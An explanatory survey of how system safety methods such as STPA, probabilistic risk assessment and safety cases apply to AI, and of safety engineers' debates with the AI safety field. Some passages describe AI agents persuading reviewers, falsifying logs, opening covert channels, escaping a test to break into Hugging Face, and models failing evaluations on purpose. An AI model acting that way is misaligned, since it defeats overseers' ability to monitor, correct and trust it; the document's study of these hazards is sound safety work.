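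Rismani and colleagues themselves judged which findings were new by comparing them with published research and news reports. Four of the six researchers had training or experience in the two methods, but none had ten years in safety engineering. They also acknowledged that companies keep problems between teams confidential. A late requirement may therefore be new to the research literature even if everyone at the company already knows about it.

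Each analysis of one stage took the lead author only 10 to 12 hours, and none required details of the image model. Neither method extended to the model's internals, because the group found it hard to divide the network into components for an FMEA or to draw it as a set of controllers for an STPA.

### Changes to STPA

Dobbe, who had earlier urged AI researchers to adopt system safety, co-wrote the 2024 paper. It looked more closely at what STPA requires when part of the system learns. Besides the image generator, it covered a Dutch alarm that predicts infections in premature babies and a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient.

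| Step of STPA | Result | Assumption that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Name the losses, the hazards and the system's boundary | Adapted: analysts added losses such as privacy and creativity, and drew boundaries around how people develop and use the AI | People agree on what counts as harm, and developers control what goes on inside the product |
| Draw who controls what | Adapted: the same part can be a controller in one setting and under control in another | Each part has a fixed role |
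| List unsafe control actions | Transferred almost unchanged | None |
| Find the causes | Adapted: analysts added causes that arise when retraining, updates or new uses outpace the safeguards | The system's abilities stay the same |

The same infection alarm software can play different roles in different hospitals. Doctors control how the ward uses the alarm if they are free to ignore it. But if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls the doctors, even though its makers describe it as a decision aid. That hospital needs some other way to stop a false alarm from leading to a wrong diagnosis.

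The alarm might pass a test of accuracy and still contribute to a death because a doctor trusts it too much or misreads it. Rismani and colleagues found this hazard, which a test of the software alone can miss, by analysing the data, the software and the doctor together. The lead author did the analyses and checked them against published work and with specialists, so this study too had no independent judge. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, analyse the same system and compare their lists, because each analyst's values and simplifications affect the result.

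### An AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a harder case than those three systems, none of which was an AI agent. In this case, a company's staff use an AI agent for research without knowing whether they can trust it. The loss Mylius studied was the possible theft of the company's code by the agent. He compared his results with an earlier safety-case sketch of the same scenario, which was not meant to be exhaustive.

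Mylius found several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Staff might detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. The agent might persuade a human reviewer that suspicious work was harmless. A safety command might fail because of a bug, and the failure would go unnoticed unless something checked that the command had worked.

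The case in which an agent persuades its reviewer matters most for the argument that AI is too different for the old methods. STPA can account for a machine that deceives people. The analyst writes down the assumption that nobody can manipulate the reviewer, asks what happens if it is false, and looks for a remedy, such as a second reviewer or less contact between the agent and the first one. However, the analysis does not estimate how likely the deception is, and an agent searching for a way around the safeguards may find one that the analyst did not list.

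One hazard in Mylius's paper was an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, which OpenAI's agents did about a year later. But Mylius took his hazards from a list of threats that he assumed the company already had, and used STPA to work out how they could come about, so STPA did not identify this hazard.

Mylius judged the results himself, with comments from ten reviewers, including John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Mylius's supervisor, Benjamin Hilton, co-wrote the sketch. This is closer contact between the two fields than anything in the early years. Mylius thinks another systematic method might have found these causes as well as STPA did. He contrasts STPA with what the frontier companies had published, which mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

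Mylius also hoped that AI could take over part of the work, because STPA divides an analysis into small tasks whose results people can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with such analyses. The hazards it lists include a report being emailed before anyone has resolved its errors, and a tampered system description misdirecting the whole analysis. The second would be especially serious if the AI doing the analysis had a reason to hide something.

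### Probabilities without failure records

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why a calculation like the *Reactor Safety Study*'s fails for AI. Analysts cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. The network's behaviour also changes when developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways that no diagram includes, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers never considered.

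Barrett and Baum left the probabilities out of their 2016 fault tree because too many were unknown. Wisakanto and colleagues later included probabilities in a rougher form. Richard Mallah, one of Wisakanto's co-authors, had spoken at the Carnegie Mellon workshop in 2016.

In this method, assessors first review an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. They imagine one feature at a time at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from dangerous abilities as well as from useful tasks done badly. They then trace how the harm could spread through society and estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

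Assessors therefore estimate the probabilities by judgement, drawing on test results and experience with similar systems. Written scales with reference examples help them calibrate their estimates. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the deaths it would cause between 100 and 1,000. The expected number of deaths per year is then between 0.1 and 10. That is precise enough to rank the accident above one with fewer than 0.01 expected deaths per year, but not to rank it against one with a range of 1 to 100.

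Broad bands partly address the complaint of Ridgway, the safety engineer, that fault trees present guesses as precise numbers. Choosing a band is still a guess, and two assessors may choose differently. The common scales are meant to make ratings consistent, but small disagreements can compound. If an accident needs three steps, each band covers a factor of ten, and one assessor always chooses the band above the other's, multiplying the steps gives totals that differ by a factor of 1,000. To measure agreement, several teams would have to rate the same system independently. Without that measurement, a regulator comparing two report cards can't tell whether they differ because of the AI systems or because of the assessors.

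This version keeps much of the older method. Assessors still trace chains of causes, combine likelihood with severity and record their assumptions. However, they had to use bands instead of failure rates, and calculating from separate components did not work at all. Testing cannot make up for this, because it can prove that an AI is able to do something but not that it is unable to. Wisakanto and colleagues also chose breadth over depth, accepting mediocre answers so that they could address the right questions.

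### Claims, arguments and evidence

Rushby has worked on safety cases with Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, divide a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A hospital could make a simple case for the infection alarm, here with invented details:

- **Claim:** The alarm is safe to use on this ward.
- **Argument:** The alarm can harm a baby in two ways. It can miss an infection while the doctors rely on its silence, or it can lead them to treat a healthy baby. Both are rare enough to accept.
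- **Evidence about missed infections:** In tests on the ward's past records, the alarm caught nearly all infections. In a trial, doctors who used it noticed the remaining ones as quickly as doctors who did not.
- **Evidence about needless treatment:** Doctors order a blood test before treating a baby, and an audit confirms that they do.

Setting out the case in this way makes it easier to challenge. A critic might object that the ward has changed its treatments since it collected the records, or that doctors in a trial are more alert than usual. If the hospital had tested only the software, readers would see that the second half of the evidence about missed infections was missing.

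Mylius shows how an STPA can supply the claims. The top claim is that the system is safe to use in a certain setting. Below it, the developer claims to have prevented each loss, then each hazard that could lead to the loss, then each unsafe control action, and finally each cause. The evidence goes under the claims about causes. If an incident reveals a new cause, the developer can see which claims it undermines.

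The format transfers easily to AI, but the top claim may not. The standard top claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers a system only while it operates "within its defined scope". The infection alarm has a defined scope, but a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, law and chemistry does not, so its developer cannot list every use and argue that each is safe.

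One solution is to make a narrower claim, so that the developer doesn't have to account for everything the model might do. In "Safety Case Template for Frontier AI: A Cyber Inability Argument", one of the works listed in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Goemans and colleagues give a template for arguing that a model lacks the abilities that would create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer describes how attackers might use the model, chooses test tasks that represent those uses, and presents evidence that the model cannot do them.

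The argument infers a lack of ability from failed tests, an inference that Wisakanto and colleagues distrust. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. A pump does not behave differently when inspected, but a model might, and the template then works only if the developer adds separate evidence that the model was trying. Once a model can do the tasks, the template no longer applies and the developer needs a different argument, such as one about safeguards.

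Goemans and colleagues wrote a safety case template for developers to fill in, so it shows that somebody can structure such a case but not that a real model would satisfy it. Many other works in the same list are also sketches, templates or examples. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that none of the research it cites on safety cases for alignment had been formally peer reviewed, and suggests that the frontier companies' short timescales are the reason.

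### Guards and layers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can make a strong case for an AI component by itself. They reason that if a system has run for some number of hours in testing without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Engineers can predict much further ahead from a test when they understand the design. If they are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, a trouble-free test lets them predict trouble-free operation for about ten times as long as the test. Suppose a new aircraft computer will fly for a total of 100,000 hours in its first year. A trouble-free test of 10,000 hours is enough to approve it for that year, and the year's record then helps to justify approving it for the next. But the engineers'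 initial confidence has to come from examining how the system works. They cannot examine a neural network in that way, so they have to rely on testing alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend backing up the AI with simpler systems that engineers understand. Nuclear plants already have such layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a second system steps in if the plant drifts towards its limits, and a third shuts the plant down if it crosses them. The safety case depends mainly on the third. The second reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a self-driving car, one AI could drive, another could watch for danger, and a conventional emergency brake could act as the last layer, much like the Volvo brake that Uber switched off.

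A guard works less well when it needs AI to function. An automatic brake can detect an obstacle in the road without identifying it, but a guard on a chatbot has to assess the situation, sometimes without the necessary information. For example, the same request to rewrite an essay may come from a person writing in a second language or from a plagiarist.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis feasible for AI with a specific function, though it needs new or revised methods. For example, they suggest adding "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive" to the guide words of ICI's hazard and operability study. They also cite an STPA by Jatho and colleagues of two existing systems, one that monitors prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system. The analysis identified previously unrecognised hazards.

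Two leading safety engineers think developers of general-purpose AI have to build in broad protections and leave the specific hazards to whoever uses the model in a product. For artificial general intelligence, they consider it impossible to identify the hazards and suitable precautions in advance. John Fox had told MIRI much the same about a medical superintelligence. On this point the two engineers agree with the early AI safety community, which had argued that methods for ordinary machines would not be enough.

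But they also use the community's concern to criticize its methods. They suggest that a risk to human existence might call for a failure rate as low as one in a trillion. Yet the companies that warn of such risks rely mainly on "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave. For the most critical aircraft software, gathering evidence of safety typically costs more than developing the software. They want companies to specify how each catastrophe could happen and how severe it would be, and then decide how much evidence they need.

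### Comparisons and outcomes

Most of these trials show that a method produced a useful list, but it is harder to tell whether the list was better than what the same people would have written without the method. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues used two methods on the image generator, but the same people did both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. Mylius compared his STPA with a document written for another purpose. A fair trial would randomly assign similar teams to different methods, give them the same system and the same number of hours, and have judges assess the results without knowing which team used which method.

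Such trials are possible. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares fault trees, FMEA and STPA on ordinary safety-critical software. It also cites a study that applied STPA and a standard aviation process to the same system. The STPA analysis included hazards that the other process had left out, especially in software, human factors and operations.

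The closest thing to data on outcomes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. According to Mylius, Google concluded that if it had corrected the defects they found in advance, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is better evidence than a list of possible hazards because the incidents happened, but Google made the judgement in hindsight, and it concerns service outages rather than harm caused by AI.

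No such check exists for catastrophes caused by AI, since none has happened. If a company adopts STPA and then avoids a catastrophe, the method may have prevented it, or there may have been little danger. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face allow a partial test. Analysts who know nothing of an incident could study the system as it was beforehand and list what could go wrong, and others could check whether the list includes what did.

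The trials also have limited relevance to the early years, because they relied on systems and companies that already existed. Rismani's group needed hardly any information about the image model, but it needed 23 people who built or worked with such software. In 2005 nobody could have interviewed the staff of a company that made advanced AI. By 2016 Google and OpenAI had research teams, managers and deadlines, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had several authors who worked at those companies.

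## Safety engineers who joined or criticised the field, and how they were received

Heidy Khlaaf has a doctorate in formal verification and has audited safety-critical software for systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. She led the safety evaluation of Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021. Later she directed AI assurance at the security company Trail of Bits, where she led the cyber evaluations for the 2023 launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. She sits on the international standards committee for AI and is in an expert network that advises the United Nations.

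According to her biography at the AI Now Institute, the research organisation where she now works, AI laboratories generally use the framework she developed at OpenAI, which compares a model's performance with an assessment of its risks. An employer's biography is unlikely to understate her influence, but her listed roles were to evaluate and advise, with no stated power to delay a release.

The British institute also tried system safety. In *Engineering a safer world* (2026), which shares its title with one of Leveson's books, a former staff member describes using one of her diagrams in 2024 as a starting point for studying how people might lose control of AI. The diagram shows who oversees whom, from government down to the people who run a system, and the analyst looks for ways each of them could lose control. For example, a company observes an AI agent through its logs, so it can't see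 what the agent is doing if the agent falsifies them. If AI does most of a company's research, fewer employees could notice a problem and report it. The former staff member gives no example of a decision that this analysis changed.

Job titles don't reliably show whether a company has hired safety specialists. OpenAI advertised for a *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* to join a team that builds software platforms for measuring risk and enforcing safeguards. This work overlaps with that of safety engineers, who also monitor systems in use, but the job is for a software developer.

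### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf (2023) argued on Twitter that aligning an AI with its makers' intentions does not make it safe, because a system can harm people by doing exactly what its makers intended. A delivery robot that takes the fastest route, as its owner wished, may knock over pedestrians. Alignment researchers could reply that the owner also wishes not to hurt anyone, so the dispute is partly about words. Khlaaf's later work with her colleague Sarah Myers West raises a more practical problem.

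Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of keeping safety engineers' terms while dropping the methods behind them, which they call "safety revisionism". They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to take.

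Engineers can use a limit of this kind to work out how reliable a safety system must be. Suppose that the pressure in a chemical tank would rise dangerously once a year, and that the regulator tolerates one explosion in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act, or 0.02 per cent of the time. This requirement falls in the third of four standard "safety integrity levels", which covers failure rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The company then writes a safety case to argue that its shutdown system is good enough.

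Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set the target, which should be set first. Other developers propose to argue that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they give no probability and do not define a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether they have succeeded. AI companies have also changed the meaning of "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use the term for provoking a model into harmful answers and then adjusting its safeguards, which does not test how the organisation responds to an attack.

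They think this looser usage has made safety easier to dismiss. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and called instead for things like reliable power plants, whose reliability owes much to safety engineers.

The missing thresholds are a serious gap. Even if nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe, an AI company could state what chance it would accept and admit that it lacks the evidence. Khlaaf and West's treatment of AI autonomy as speculative is less convincing now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fifteen months after they wrote. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of the models' autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. She is probably right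 about prevention, since a routine check would have found the agents' covert channel. But the agents also searched persistently for ways round their restrictions, and an engineer who did not expect that would design weaker barriers.

### The International AI Safety Report

In late January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded about a week later. Dobbe, who trained in control engineering, once held a research post at AI Now, so his criticism and Khlaaf's are not entirely independent.

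The experts recommended system safety, which they described as using engineering and management to find and control hazards throughout a system's life. For general-purpose AI, they included human factors and the structure of organisations. Dobbe welcomed the recommendation but pointed out that the executive summary omits it. The glossary also makes the advice hard to follow, because it defines a system as AI models combined with components such as filters and user interfaces, without the people who use them, and defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

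Dobbe thinks the experts confused safety with reliability, the same mistake Leveson made when the engineer from Hughes telephoned her. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews receive fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

He also blames what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but a programmer can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case. Because safety depends on where and how people use a system, he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction. He would often prefer simpler models for dangerous work.

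This is sensible advice for a hospital or a power company choosing software, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents. If an AI can leave the setting its operators planned for, the operators also need to know how it tends to behave elsewhere.

The recommendation of system safety does not seem to have changed the field's priorities much. In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues described the field as still relying mainly on technical remedies, citing the report and another 2025 publication led by its chair, Yoshua Bengio.

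### Six lessons and the power to stop a launch

Kroll and colleagues name six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn from disasters, and they think AI developers are failing to learn them too.

| Lesson | Earlier case | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| People underestimate risk | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which *Challenger* could launch safely | Companies treat a good test score as safety |
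| Incentives reward growth | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Rushing becomes normal | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine *Scorpion*'s overhaul, and it later sank | Customers come to depend on products still in testing |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test revealed a danger, and later collapsed | Meta ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls, a former employee testified |
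| Safe parts do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed interacted disastrously | Companies leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Operators take the blame | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France 447 | The "human in the loop" answers for the machine's mistakes |

These are selected examples, and Kroll and colleagues do not measure how common each problem is among AI companies. Safety scientists also disagree about the disasters, including whether Chernobyl was a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

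Safety engineers who join AI companies need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions if they are to be useful critics. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching *Challenger* in the cold but could not stop the launch. Organisations sometimes appoint an official dissenter, but experiments have found that this has little effect when the dissent is insincere or colleagues regard it as a formality.

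Kroll and colleagues found a better arrangement inside the technology industry. Google and other companies employ "site reliability engineers" to keep online services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A service that must be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the company postpones new features. Managers can often override the rule, but the company's culture discourages this, so the engineers do not have to win the same argument before every launch.

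This works because customers leave a service that keeps failing. A company has less to gain from preventing harm to people who are not its customers, and Kroll and colleagues think the commitment in those cases has to come from outside pressure, such as regulation.

### How far the word "safety" should stretch

Not every safety specialist wants AI researchers to return to the engineers' definition. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Fearnley and Habli, a member of the safety engineering group at York, describes the change without calling it progress or decline. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a stronger child, but it now includes milder acts and online harassment between adults.

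Fearnley and Habli start from a definition common in industry, under which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the concept has broadened to include other kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and existential risk. It also now includes, they say, milder harm to health, such as the anxiety or loneliness that a chatbot may cause.

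They see advantages in this. Developers who write safety cases now have to state which harms they mean, who might suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable. But if "safety" covers every value, it gives engineers little guidance. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that governments had stretched the term to "pretty much all values under the sun".

Existential risk fits Fearnley and Habli's account awkwardly. An AI that killed everyone would harm human health, so the oldest definition of safety already covers extinction. They reply in part that existential risk also includes people's loss of control over their own future, which is a different kind of harm. The term "creep" is also misleading as history, because the AI safety community began with catastrophe and only later extended the label to ordinary harms.

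Safety engineers were still debating how far their own profession should extend. In May 2024, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked readers of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter whether the profession could realistically widen its scope to cover the less tangible harms of AI. Khlaaf, by contrast, wants AI researchers to respect the profession's existing boundaries.

### Whether safety specialists stayed away

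In 2026, a practising systems safety engineer criticised both fields on an online forum for effective altruists. The engineer had designed safety cases, attended police-led investigations of failures, worked on autonomous machines and campaigned about existential risk. In talks with the engineer, several AI organisations had been seriously sceptical that systems safety applied to their work and had preferred the usual methods of computer science.

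The engineer said the two fields' problems were much the same. When safety engineers specify what an autonomous machine should do, they imagine that it will interpret each instruction in the narrowest and least helpful way, a problem alignment researchers call reward hacking. But the engineer also thought that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume their methods will carry over unchanged, and that many refuse to see AI risk as a problem at all.

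This is one person's account, and it names no organisations. But it criticises both sides, which makes it more credible than a complaint about only one, and it provides some direct support for the explanation that safety science stayed away. Nobody replied to the post at first.

*Risk Analysis* published work on human extinction in 2007, SAFECOMP hosted a workshop on AI safety engineering in 2018, and Salmon's group presented its first paper on artificial general intelligence in 2019. A few articles and a workshop show that safety engineering was not closed to AI safety, but they do not amount to wide interest. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports that the 383 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed came partly from established safety-engineering outlets. That is evidence of interest in AI by 2023, but not necessarily in advanced AI or in the early years. A year-by-year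 search of the main safety journals would be a better test of early interest.

Ward's account suggests that safety engineers had little to work on in AI safety in 2000, because they write requirements for particular systems. Fearnley and Habli report that most writing on safety cases still concerns physical harm.

Some engineers offered help once AI companies had published safety plans. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's experience of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to these plans, and begins with the question "What is the system?" Even so, in *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety*, the philosopher Dung told Foom Magazine that he was surprised how little systematic work existed on applying "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection, to AI. He and a machine-learning researcher had done some of the basic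 work themselves. He overstated the gap slightly, since Bloomfield and Rushby had already described layered protection for AI in 2024.

### The case for a separate field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that calling AI safety a branch of safety engineering adds nothing if it means only that both fields try to prevent harm, and is harmful if it means that AI safety researchers have to use engineers' methods. The second meaning would exclude useful work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used in training. They also doubt that traditional safety engineering has any equivalent of an AI that pursues its own goals.

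For similar reasons, they reject a field devoted only to catastrophe. A language model's training data can lead it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, so research on one may help with the other. They want companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams.

Their licensing example is weak, because nuclear plants operate under licences and safety specialists know licensing well. Safety science is also broader than engineering, as the influence of the sociologist Charles Perrow shows. The philosophical example is better, because hazard analysis cannot establish whether intelligent machines in general would seek power. But the argument is about where to draw the field's boundary, and someone who accepted all of it could still hire safety engineers.

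In 2021 Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called the AI safety community's wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. He wanted researchers to write hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave in each kind of use and how much error was acceptable.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He had worked for six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They first established exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, then predicted its performance from its parts and compared the predictions with detailed measurements. Any mismatch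 would reveal something they had overlooked. The spacecraft instrument worked on its first flight, although nobody could test it near the Sun beforehand.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could write such a specification for an AI able to found and run a company like Amazon. In 1994 not even Jeff Bezos could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. Byrnes still considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum, because the first time such AIs can seize power, they will have to behave well without a rehearsal. He admits that he does not know how to apply those practices, and he blames the companies racing to build AGI for lacking the ability, the culture and usually the desire to try.

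Less Wrong's moderators featured his post, and one reader proposed Leveson's methods, which require engineers to specify only the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. This answers the objection about Amazon, but Byrnes had already raised a second difficulty. Nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey even a rule as simple as "don't break the law" in circumstances very different from its tests, so engineers could identify a hazard and still be unable to control it.

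Other alignment researchers think an advanced AI is best compared to a disloyal employee. Engineers can test an aircraft's many parts separately, whereas the danger from an advanced AI may lie mostly in one opaque model with access to powerful tools. If so, methods for guarding against insiders would be more useful than methods from aviation.

*Engineering a safer world* combines this concern with Leveson's approach. The former staff member of the British institute thinks AI differs from other technologies because it can act on any of the people or organisations that control it. It might manipulate users, sabotage a company's research or help lobbyists weaken a regulator. Each success could make the next easier, so people might lose control gradually, through a series of smaller failures. The analyst therefore has to ask how people at every level would notice that the AI was influencing them.
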